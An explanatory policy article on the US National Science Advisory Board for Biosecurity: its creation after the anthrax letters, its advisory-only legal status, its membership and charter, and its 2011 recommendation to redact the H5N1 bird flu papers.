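# The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity: what an advisory body without decision authority can and cannot do

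## What is the NSABB and why was it created?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of outside experts that advises the United States government on biological research that someone could misuse or that could start an outbreak. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the board in March 2004 and assigned the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to run it. NIH is the HHS agency that Reason (2025) calls the primary funder of life science research. The board is legally a federal advisory committee, which means that its members make recommendations and the officials they advise decide. It cannot approve, forbid or fund experiments. The board has up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, and also includes non-voting representatives of federal agencies.

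### Dual-use research and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause harm. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for Congress (Shea, 2007), gives the example of a 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu on what might happen if an attacker contaminated the milk supply with botulinum toxin. Food-safety officials can use such an analysis to learn where the supply needs protection, but an attacker can use it to find the same weak points.

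Much biological research could be misused, so a rule covering all dual-use research would catch a lot of ordinary work. The board therefore proposed a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). NSABB's FAQ, *Dual Use Research and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, defines DURC as research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. Competent biologists could disagree about what counts as "reasonably" or "directly". US policy used a more mechanical test. According to the minutes in NSABB (2022), a White House official described DURC to the board as work that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and one of seven categories of experiment.

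Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. Taken literally, the term covers plenty of work that worries nobody, such as a project to develop bacteria that could remove carbon dioxide from the air, which the geneticist Craig Venter described at the board's first meeting (CIDRAP News, *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research*, 2005). The dispute is about experiments on pathogens, such as altering an animal virus so that it can infect people. A laboratory might do this to learn how close the natural strains are to gaining that ability.

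Such an experiment can be dual-use research as well, since a published method may help somebody repeat it. But it also carries a danger that the milk paper did not, because an altered virus can escape from a laboratory even when everyone there means well.

### The anthrax letters and the Fink report

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians, and five people died. Congress passed two laws in 2001 and 2002, the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which tightened control over dangerous biological materials. Laboratories had to register certain pathogens, known as select agents, keep them physically secure and deny certain people access to them. (Investigators later attributed the letters to someone at a US Army research institute, which prompted a further round of reviews, as AAAS, AAU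 and APLU's *Competing Responsibilities* notes.)

Locks and registers protect vials but do little to control knowledge, which leaves a laboratory in journal articles and conference talks. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, examined this gap between April 2002 and January 2003. The committee was chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, and its work is usually called the Fink report. When the report came out, California Healthline's *National Research Council Calls for More Oversight of Biotechnology Research* quoted Fink as saying that "the technology that protects us can also be used to cause harm". The Council released the report in October 2003, and the published book is dated 2004.

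The central finding of the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* was that no national or international review body had the authority or the responsibility to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. The National Academies committee proposed a system with several stages to fill this gap.

The committee started from seven classes of "experiments of concern". These experiments would defeat a vaccine, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the range of hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or make it usable as a weapon. More than twenty years later, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defined dangerous gain-of-function research using a list of outcomes that overlaps heavily with the committee's.

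Under the Fink committee's proposal, a researcher planning such an experiment would disclose it on an existing form. Universities with NIH money for genetic engineering had to run Institutional Biosafety Committees, local panels that checked the work for safety, and about 400 had registered with NIH. The local committee would clear most projects itself and send the difficult ones to an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH body that had overseen gene-splicing research. From there, a project might go to the NIH director "for approval or denial of permission to proceed". The Fink committee wanted government to stay out of publication. Journals and scientists would police that themselves, and the government could classify a result if it really needed to keep it secret.

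The committee proposed putting a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense at the top of this system. The board would keep the list of experiments up to date, help journal editors and professional societies, bring scientists and security officials into regular contact, and advise on particular cases, including manuscripts on request. The committee saw a trade-off between an independent board and a formal adviser to a federal agency. It chose to put the board in HHS, partly because the rest of the system would be there too.

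So the Fink committee wanted the board only to advise, in a system where someone else had a veto.

### The board that HHS set up

The Fink committee had proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense to advise the HHS secretary. On 4 March 2004, HHS announced a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that would also advise the NIH director and the heads of every federal department that conducts or supports life sciences research (HHS, 2004).

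The Fink report was only part of the reason for the board's creation. NSABB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an early page written for the public, credits the report with an important contribution but adds that the Administration had already begun its own examination of security in biological research. The page also says that the board "differs somewhat" from the one the committee proposed, without explaining how.

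The important difference from the Fink committee's plan was in the system around the board. Under that plan, difficult experiments would go to a body at NIH, and if necessary to the NIH director, for approval or rejection. The NSABB's founding charter had no such step. Among the board's twelve duties, which Shea lists, was advising on how local committees should refer difficult experiments to it "for guidance". The Fink committee also wanted review to cover all relevant research institutions, including those without NIH money, but HHS limited the board's subject to research that the federal government conducts or supports.

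The choice is defensible, since HHS called the board a first step and it would have been odd to set up an approval process before anyone had agreed on what needed approval. The NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, said that NIH's experience with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had helped it design the new board as a public forum for discussion. In *New US board for biosecurity*, Miller described the approach as voluntary and based on guidelines rather than laws with penalties. But local oversight was slow to follow. In its early answers to the public, the NSABB stated that university committees' duties had not changed, and in an edition from the Obama years it still said that those committees had no mandate to review DURC.

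Miller reported in *Biosecurity a no-show* that the board still had no members months after the announcement. HHS (2005) named the first 24 members on 29 June 2005, and they first met the next day, with Dennis Kasper of Harvard Medical School as chair.

### Who controls grants, policy, local review and publication

Since the board controls nothing itself, its influence depends on the people who do.

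HHS and NIH can write safety rules into the terms of their grants, and a scientist who breaks the rules may lose the grant and the chance of another. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that federal policies of this kind lack the force of law but become mandatory in practice for anyone who wants the funding. They generally don't apply to a company that pays for its own experiments. The main exception is the select agent regulations, which apply to every laboratory in the country, however it is funded, but cover only listed agents and toxins.

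HHS cannot set grant conditions for the Department of Defense or the Department of Agriculture, which support their own life sciences research. Government-wide policy comes from the White House, chiefly from its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works with the National Security Council. According to the minutes in NSABB (2016), the board would adopt and submit its recommendations on gain-of-function research, and the White House would then lead policymaking, with those recommendations as one of several inputs.

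The strength of local review is that universities control what happens in their buildings, and their biosafety committees see a project before anyone else does. It is usually criticized for that same closeness. Critics whom Shea cites doubted that an institution with a stake in its own research programme would look hard for dangers in it. The committees also relied largely on volunteers. As of 2007, nobody had established what would happen if a committee objected to an experiment on security grounds and the researcher disagreed.

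The government has the least influence over publication, which journals control. HHS objected to the milk paper, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed it but then published it. The authors were not federal employees and had used no federal money, so HHS had no grant it could threaten to withdraw.

In a second case from 2005, the HHS secretary asked the NSABB for its opinion on a paper that *Science* was about to publish. In it, scientists, several of them federal employees, reported that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The board unanimously agreed that the benefit of the information outweighed the risk of misuse. It recommended publishing the paper with an editorial on biosecurity, and *Science* published both.

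This is weak evidence of the board's influence, although some observers counted it as an early success, because the advice matched what everyone with power over the matter already wanted. The directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had both read the paper and favoured publication. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, complained of an "11th-hour intervention" and wrote that he would have published even against the board's advice, unless the government had classified the article. He also thought the board should develop general principles rather than review individual papers, although its charter provided for guidance on specific experiments that were novel or unusually complex. Even if *Science* had refused, half the work might still have been published, because the British journal *Nature* had a companion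 paper with part of the virus's genetic sequence.

### Advising and deciding

An NSABB report does not by itself change what anyone may do. By contrast, an experiment loses its funding when NIH refuses a grant, and authors must submit elsewhere when an editor rejects their manuscript. After the NSABB finishes a report, federal agencies meet to analyse the recommendations and draw up options, often through a committee of the National Security Council or the White House science office. Officials then choose among the options, and the relevant agencies carry out the choice. A recommendation can stall at any of these points without anyone formally rejecting it.

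An expert panel without decision authority can still give an official a reason to act, or protection from criticism for acting, and a public report can make inaction awkward. Rajiv Venkayya, a White House adviser on biodefense, assured the board in its early days that "every Cabinet secretary is going to be listening". Shea quoted the remark and noted that it was unclear whether the other departments had any formal way to ask for the board's help.

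### Timeline

Meeting dates follow the list on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the agency's page about the board.

- **March 2004:** HHS creates the board.
- **December 2011:** The board advises on two unpublished bird flu papers.
- **March 2012:** The board reverses its advice on the papers.
- **May 2016:** The board meets to settle its recommendations on gain-of-function research.
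- **January 2017:** The White House issues its guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), a scheme for reviewing proposals to fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens.
- **January 2023:** The board approves a new oversight framework, as Dev reported in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*.
- **November 2024:** The board holds the latest meeting on NIH's list.
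- **July 2026:** The Administration releases a policy that bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

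## Who appoints the board, and what does the law let it do?

The HHS secretary appoints every voting member of the NSABB and chooses the chair. Most of the detailed rules are in the board's charter, which sets out its purpose, duties and membership and must be renewed by HHS every two years. Two laws take precedence over the charter. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside panels that advise the executive branch, and a short statute from December 2022 requires HHS to have the NSABB.

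### Appointment, terms and conflicts of interest

The board can have at most 25 voting members, but neither the 2022 statute nor the April 2024 charter, the latest on NIH's page about the board, sets a minimum, so a secretary can leave seats empty. Members serve overlapping terms of up to four years. Someone whose term has run out can stay until the secretary appoints a successor, so a secretary can keep a member on by not appointing one. A group of members can also be replaced at once. In July 2014, NIH emailed a group of long-serving members to tell them it had their replacements, according to Begley and Morgan (2014).

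The board's 2024 charter drops two of HHS's older rules on appointment. Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, filed in April 2016, the secretary consulted the heads of other departments that conduct or support life science research before appointing anyone, and every member had to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher. HHS could still ask members to get clearances now, but a member without one cannot read a classified assessment of who might want to misuse a result, and has to rely on what officials are willing to say in an open meeting.

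Voting members are special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government temporarily or part-time and usually keep a main job elsewhere. They serve as individual experts, so a Stanford professor on the board does not represent Stanford. They also come under federal ethics rules. A call for members of a similar HHS panel gives an idea of what this involves: ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* warns applicants that they will have to disclose their finances before they can get ethics clearance. (ASPR is the department's preparedness office.)

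Members also have to watch for conflicts of interest while they serve. At the board's February 2022 meeting, NIH official Jessica Tucker reminded them to disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts, according to the minutes in NSABB (2022). NIH asks members to stay out of discussions of any issue that could affect, or appear to affect, their interests.

This rule works for a question about one laboratory or manuscript, where a single member may have a stake and the rest do not. It is much less useful when the board advises on rules for a whole field, because most of the scientists present have some interest in the answer. If they all left, few people who understood the experiments would remain.

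The 2016 charter allowed non-voting members from fifteen parts of the federal government but required none. The 2022 statute requires at least one from each of eight: HHS, the Departments of Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security, Energy and State, the White House science office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary can add others. The board can therefore consult people who know how the agencies work and who may later have to carry out its advice, but it also deliberates in front of agencies whose programmes it is assessing. Around 2016, the non-voting members included Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that funds most of NIH's infectious disease research.

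### How many members are scientists in the field?

Two rosters give some idea of the mix of scientists and security specialists that HHS chose. One, which NSABB issued in about 2016, lists 22 voting members, and the other, attached to the February 2022 minutes, lists 16. The table counts each member once, by the main job shown on the roster.

| Field of main job | About 2016 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
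| Microbiology or virology | 7 | 3 |
| Other laboratory biology and bioengineering | 2 | 2 |
| Biosafety and research compliance | 1 | 2 |
| Public health, epidemiology and hospital preparedness | 3 | 2 |
| Animal and plant health | 2 | 2 |
| Biodefense and national security | 2 | 1 |
| Ethics or law | 1 | 1 |
| Companies and trade associations | 1 | 2 |
| University leadership, science policy and scientific meetings | 3 | 1 |
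| **Total** | **22** | **16** |

Some of these placements are debatable. Joseph Kanabrocki, whom the table counts under biosafety in 2016, was also a professor of microbiology. Christine Grant had a law degree but ran a diagnostics company. Job titles also omit earlier careers. Rachel Levinson, listed in 2022 as a university research administrator, had previously been assistant director for life sciences at the White House science office.

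The rosters do not list members' experiments, so they do not show how many members did the kind of research under review. Counting the microbiologists and virologists gives a rough estimate, probably too high, since most people in those fields never try to make a pathogen more dangerous. They made up about a third of the board in 2016 and under a fifth in 2022, so scientists who might have wanted to do these experiments themselves were almost certainly a minority both times.

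Members' employers are a better reason for concern. Universities and medical colleges were the main employer of 15 of the 22 members in 2016 and 11 of the 16 in 2022 (counting one emerita professor). These institutions would have to comply with stricter rules and might lose grants under them. Only three members in 2016 and two in 2022 had jobs in security, ethics or law. One argument for this balance is that judging a proposed experiment takes technical knowledge, for example to tell whether a safer one would answer the same question. But microbiologists have no special expertise in deciding how much risk the public should bear for that answer, because that isn't a technical question.

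The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done, and it requires safeguards against improper influence by whoever appoints the members (U.S. Code, 2024). The Act sets no quotas and leaves the appointing official a lot of discretion, but that discretion has limits. Health Policy Watch's *A String of Erratic Decisions* reports that in 2026 a federal judge ruled that the health secretary's dismissal of an entire vaccine committee had violated a law on advisory boards.

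### Why the board can only advise

Congress passed the Act because advisory committees were seen as duplicative, inefficient and poorly controlled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The Act aimed to make committees more open to the public and keep them firmly under the control of the officials they advise.

Section 1008 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to use advisory committees such as the NSABB "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. A related section leaves the decision with the official or agency concerned. HHS therefore could not have given the board a veto over experiments by writing one into the charter. Congress could grant a veto by statute, or a president by directive, but the 2022 statute provides only for "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations", and the 2024 charter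 uses the same words.

The law requires officials to respond only to advisory committees that advise the president. When such a committee submits a public report to him, the president or a delegate has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The NSABB's charter directs it to advise the HHS secretary, the NIH director and other departments and agencies. The White House science office has asked for the board's advice and often acts on it, but the board does not formally report to the president, so the one-year deadline does not apply to its reports.

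The openness rules are more useful to the board. It must announce its meetings and hold them in public, including votes on recommendations, unless the secretary closes one on specified legal grounds. An annual report must cover any meeting that NIH closes in whole or in part. Anyone can inspect the board's records, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law. These rules make it harder for an official who ignores the board's advice to pretend that it never gave any, which gives the board some protection when it has no other power over the people it advises.

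### Who calls the meetings

NIH assigns one of its employees to be the board's designated federal officer. The officer calls or approves every meeting, including those of working groups, and prepares and approves the agenda. The officer must attend and can adjourn a meeting when that is in the public interest. Under the 2024 charter, the board should meet about three times a year (two under the 2016 charter), but on an "as-needed basis", and the officer decides when there is a need. Neither charter gives the chair or a group of members the power to call a meeting.

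The board can have smaller working groups only if the federal officer sets them up. These groups must take their findings to the full board and normally cannot report directly to an official. So if NIH does not convene the full board, even work that board members have finished cannot become formal advice.

The board has modest resources. In 2016 HHS estimated that it would need one and a half staff years annually. By 2024 the estimate was a fifth of a staff year, or about one day a week of one person's time. The estimated annual cost, excluding staff, fell from $274,900 to $147,127 over the same period. The board may have used more than these estimates in a busy year, but one day a week doesn't allow for much research between meetings.

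The charter also determines which questions reach the board. The founding charter gave the board a duty to provide guidance on particular experiments. By 2016 the charter no longer included that duty, although the secretary could still direct the board to take up any other issue. The remaining duties concerned policy, education and international work, and the board was to carry out several of them only "as requested". In February 2022 a member asked whether the board would examine how individual grants had been approved. Gerald Parker, then the chair, replied that an advisory body did not need to go down to that level.

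Until the end of 2022, the board's existence also depended on its charter. The Act lets an agency head set up a committee by formally determining that it is in the public interest, and NIH repeated that determination each time the charter came up for renewal. The wording of the determination hardly changed between NIH's *Notice of Charter Renewal for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2010) and its *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018). Under the 2016 charter, the board would end after two years unless HHS renewed it, so the secretary could have ended it by letting the deadline pass.

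### What Congress changed in December 2022

Congress had legislated about the board once before, in a 2006 law on pandemic preparedness. The law asked the board to advise on training for people who work in maximum-containment laboratories and on whether the country had enough of those laboratories. The board was to do this only "when requested by the Secretary", according to the note in Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*. The provision did not require HHS to keep the board.

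On 29 December 2022 Congress added a section on the board to the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 283r, reproduced by FindLaw). Under it, the HHS secretary, acting through the NIH director, "shall establish" the board. This made the board what federal regulations call a non-discretionary committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What Policies Apply to Advisory Committees Established Within the Executive Branch?* explains that an agency head has no legal discretion to end such a committee.

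The 2022 law also added biosafety, which includes accidents, to the board's standing remit. The 2016 charter covered biosecurity, meaning the misuse of dual-use research. The board had already advised on accidents, but at the government's specific request. The law lists fields of expertise for the voting members: biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, plus any others the secretary thinks appropriate.

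A less obvious change is in how the statute describes the board's main duty, advising on oversight of dual-use research. The duties from 2006 still depend on a request from the secretary, but this one does not. On a plain reading, the board can now give such advice without being asked. It would still have to adopt the advice at a meeting, and an NIH employee still controls the calendar and the agenda.

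Section 283r doesn't require the board to meet or NIH to convene it. It sets no deadline for reports and no minimum number of members. Officials don't have to consult the board before they change policy or fund an experiment, and they don't have to reply to its recommendations. A secretary could probably satisfy most of the statute with a current charter and a few qualified members who never meet.

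The National Biodefense Science Board, an HHS panel, has somewhat tighter rules. It has 13 voting seats, including four for industry, four for academia and one for a state, tribal, territorial or local health official. Its reports can go to committees of Congress as well as to the department. HHS does not have to follow its advice, but members of Congress who have received a report can more easily ask what the department did about it.

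Congress also delayed the new statutory duties until the board had finished the work it started before the law passed, including its review of policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

### The present board

HHS named Levinson chair in January 2025 to succeed Parker, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025). She works at Arizona State University and had been a voting member since at least February 2022. Her appointment came less than two months after the board received a new assignment on AI models and other computational tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. No later change of chair is known.

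The rest of the board's current membership cannot be confirmed. As of 1 September 2026, the roster on NIH's page listed only five voting members: Levinson; Shannon Benjamin of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks; the biomedical engineer Karmella Haynes; Syra Madad, who runs a programme on dangerous infections for New York City's public hospitals; and the immunologist Dennis Metzger. It also listed eleven non-voting officials.

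There are good reasons to doubt this list. It still named Jeffery Taubenberger as acting director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, but NTD's *Doctor Appointed to Lead NIH's Infectious Disease Institute* (2026) reported that John Powers had taken over that job by June. All five listed voting members were also on the board in February 2022, so any four-year term running then would have ended by February 2026. They may have stayed on without successors, as the charter allows, had their terms renewed, or left without NIH updating the page.

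If the roster is accurate, the board is short of some of the expertise that Congress named. None of the five members has a post in ethics now that the philosopher Alex John London is off the list. Kenneth Bernard, a former White House biodefense official, is off it too, and the closest to a national security post is Madad's fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. A board this small could also act with very few members taking part. A quorum is a majority of the members eligible to vote, not counting those who recuse themselves. Three of the five would normally make a quorum, but if two had conflicts, two of the remaining three would be enough.

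Vacancies on advisory bodies are common at NIH. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Patty Murray complained that the agency had not replaced members of its institutes' advisory councils when their terms ended, and its director, Jay Bhattacharya, answered that he had ordered the institutes to nominate new ones. Abrams (2026) recounts the exchange in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* and reports that HHS terminated 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025. The NSABB was not among them, and the federal database did not list it as inactive in October 2025. The 2022 statute may have protected it, although most HHS committees survived that year anyway.

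The charter's status is also uncertain. HHS filed the 2024 version on 7 April 2024, so it was due to expire on 7 April 2026. Nearly five months after that date, NIH's page had no newer version, though HHS may have renewed the charter without posting it. Under the 2024 wording, the charter lapses after two years but the board does not. If HHS has missed the renewal, the board still exists in law, but NIH has no current charter under which to convene it.

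## What did the board recommend about the bird flu papers in 2011, and why was it obeyed?

In November 2011 the NSABB recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish papers on H5N1 bird flu without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Both journals then held the papers back, although nobody had the power to make them. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. In its best-known earlier review, it had supported publishing the 2005 papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

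### The 1918 influenza papers

*Science* consulted NIH's Office of Biotechnology Activities and the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases before Michael Leavitt, the HHS secretary, asked for the 1918 review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Leavitt was asking the board to judge the government's own research. CDC (2005) announced that all the laboratory work had taken place at the agency and that NIH and the Department of Agriculture had provided some of the money.

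The board consented to publication and also favoured "making such information widely available to the scientific community", so that others could check the findings and develop tests and treatments, as quoted in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005). Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding ran two of the agencies that *Science* had consulted. They added that the techniques weren't new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them.

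Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, claimed that he could publish regardless of the board's decision. He cited NSDD-189, a presidential directive under which research stays open unless the government classifies it. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) treat his attitude as a warning in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, arguing that publishers profit from papers and that people outside government generally can't see classified threat assessments. This worry is reasonable for editors in general, though Kennedy had asked three senior officials before the board had any say.

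The microbiologist Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the bird flu dispute, later wished that the board had spent longer on the 1918 papers. He told Scientific American, for its article *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, that those papers raised many of the same issues and that a fuller review might have affected policy. The 1918 case also did not show what an editor would do if the board objected.

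### How the bird flu papers reached the board

H5N1 had been killing poultry since 1997 and occasionally infected people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes a count by Ron Fouchier and his colleagues of 577 confirmed human cases, 340 of them fatal, by January 2012. The virus did not pass easily between people, and health officials wanted to know whether it ever could.

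In 2006 an expert panel convened by NIH listed experiments on that question among its priorities for avian influenza research. NIH then commissioned and funded several projects. Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

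Keim thought they should have. The projects fell into at least two of the Fink committee's seven classes of experiments of concern, because they aimed to change which animals the virus could infect and make it spread more easily. But the classes were only a proposal. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. NIH could fund the work without consulting the NSABB.

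Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the results "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's went to *Nature*.

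According to the timeline *H5N1*, the CDC inspected the Rotterdam laboratories in February 2011. That was months before anyone reviewed the research for misuse. By the same timeline, Fouchier informed NIH and the Dutch government around the end of September. US officials then asked the board to assess the two manuscripts.

On 12 October, eight board members began to receive the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. The board made its recommendation on 21 November.

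The board recommended that the journals print the conclusions of the bird flu papers but omit the experimental details and mutation data that would enable replication. It also asked for new passages on the goals of the research, the possible benefits to public health and the safety precautions. It did not explain how flu researchers with a good reason to see the missing details would get them. *Should the new flu stay secret?* (Zimmer, 2011) reproduces the recommendation in full.

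*Science* received the recommendation verbally on 30 November and in writing the next day, according to a statement by its editor, Bruce Alberts, in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The public learned of it on 20 December, when NIH announced that HHS agreed with the board and had passed its "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors. The government was also working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the omitted details, according to the announcement, which is included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

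By then the viruses existed, so the board could no longer suggest a safer experiment, or none. It could only advise on how much of the result to share. The Hindu's *Thinking after acting* (2011) called the American response a case of shutting the stable door too late. David Fidler, who taught international law at Indiana University, said, "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it." David Relman, a member of the board, also complained of having to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

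### The board's reasons

Twenty-two board members explained their recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012. They wrote that they had agreed unanimously that the journals should greatly limit the experimental details and results.

Their argument depends on separating the papers' conclusion from the methods. The experiments showed that H5N1 could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known before, so governments could prepare for a natural virus that did the same. A health ministry can act on that warning without knowing how to make the virus. The methods, however, might help a person, organisation or government build a similar virus to do harm. If most of the benefit comes from the conclusion and most of the danger from the methods, publishing only the conclusion gives the public nearly all of the benefit at much less risk.

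The board's members feared a pandemic. They put the death rate among known human cases at 59 per cent and asked whether someone could use the research to cause an epidemic deadlier than that of 1918. They did not estimate how likely this was, which they wrote would require considering attackers' intentions and capabilities and the public's preparedness. So they based their recommendation mainly on the size of the worst case and on a duty "to do no harm".

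Some members needed persuading. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said he had been "very uncomfortable" with redaction at first and saw it as a slippery slope. He changed his mind after concluding from the data and expert analysis that the work was too easy to repeat. The public health researcher Michael Osterholm supported the research itself but said "You can't unring a bell," stressing that publication is irreversible.

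Osterholm's point that published details are hard to take back is the strongest reason for delay, since a journal can always print them later. It is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy, because it applies equally to any dangerous experiment, and the board had supported publishing the 1918 flu papers.

The members thanked Webster in the acknowledgements for contributing substantially to their statement. He had earlier sat on the panel that recommended this kind of research.

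### The objections

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that the recommendation had "no scientific basis". A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and he thought Fouchier's finding would enable only further experiments. He also argued that the purpose of a scientific paper is to let others reproduce the work, and that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. This last argument counts against controlled access as well as secrecy, because officials choosing approved readers would probably pick established flu laboratories.

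The journal *Science* wrote that many flu researchers needed the details to protect the public, especially those already working with related strains. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, acknowledged the board's motives in a statement published by the Science Media Centre but called it "essential for public health" that researchers have full details. Kawaoka also objected to the redaction and argued that the research was urgently needed to prevent pandemics (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2012). By contrast, the editorial board of *The New York Times* suggested that nobody should have done the work at all.

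Other scientists disputed the death rate. The virologist Peter Palese argued that official counts included only severe cases in hospital and missed people who had the virus without symptoms. Osterholm and a colleague, Nicholas Kelley, replied that the available blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. The board's case did not depend on a figure that high. Evans and colleagues give a fatality rate of 2.5 per cent for the 1918 pandemic, so even if the figure for H5N1 were ten times too high, a version that spread easily and stayed as lethal would be worse than the 1918 virus. It was much less clear whether the laboratory viruses had stayed as lethal.

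The hardest objection to redaction followed from the board's own reasoning. Casadevall wanted to withhold the methods because they were easy to follow. But if they relied on techniques that virologists already knew, a competent virologist who read the conclusion might work out much of the rest. In 2005 Fauci and Gerberding had argued for openness because the techniques were familiar. Redaction would therefore help mainly against people who could follow instructions but not devise them, and it would only slow down a well-equipped state laboratory. The value of that protection depends on which kind of attacker is more likely, which the board did not try to settle in its statement.

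### Why *Science* and *Nature* held the papers

The journals did not quite obey the board. It recommended that they publish shortened papers, but they published nothing for several months. The World Health Organization said they had "voluntarily deferred publication". CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) attributes the delay to the board's recommendation and notes that NIH had agreed with it.

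The government had few ways to enforce the board's recommendation. The board wrote in 2016, as quoted by Evans and colleagues, that the government had "no authority to mandate redaction, restriction, or classification" of papers it did not own or control. The research was unclassified, and NSDD-189 protected such work from later classification as far as possible. The final decision belonged to the editors and authors.

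HHS's agreement still mattered a great deal, because once the department had endorsed and delivered the advice, an editor who published in full would have been defying the government as well as a committee of scientists. HHS could also offer something in return. *Science* wrote that its response would be "heavily dependent" on a written plan for giving the omitted information to responsible scientists who asked for it. Alberts told *The New York Times* that the journal would most likely leave out some details, according to HCPLive. Holding the paper gave him time to see whether the government could produce such a plan.

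The researchers also had a financial reason to cooperate, since NIH had paid for their experiments and scientists who study dangerous viruses need expensive laboratories and steady grants. HHS's public statement did not threaten their funding, so it is an inference that this dependence influenced them, but they can hardly have overlooked it. Zimmer reported on 20 December that the researchers had decided to redact the disputed parts. Keim later said that "the investigators hated it". Their agreement also made things easier for the editors, since a journal would normally print the version that authors submit.

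The editors had also committed themselves in principle years earlier. In January 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists met to discuss papers with security risks. Campbell (2005) listed the group's members in *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, slides he showed at the NSABB's first meeting. They included Campbell himself, Gerald Fink, and the virologist Lynn Enquist, who later joined the NSABB and signed its 2012 statement. *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the group's declaration, which accepted that a paper sometimes "should be modified, or not be published". It also called for enough detail to let others reproduce the work, so Racaniello could equally have cited it.

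This commitment was partly self-protective. After the anthrax letters, scientists wanted to show that they could police themselves, and an official at the Department of Homeland Security had warned them in 2003 to devise a process before the public demanded that government do it. If the journals had ignored the first serious objection from a board made up largely of scientists, they would have given Congress a good argument for compulsory rules. The board's record also made it harder to dismiss as a habitual censor. Keim said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that the government had asked the board to review only six papers since its creation, and that most of its work had been "to push back against harsher regulations".

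Public alarm made the board's recommendation harder to refuse. The headlines had come from Fouchier's own descriptions, and *Physics Today* noted that *The New York Times* put the debate at the top of its front page. *Times* reporter William Broad wrote that the day the editors had predicted in their 2003 declaration "now seems to have arrived".

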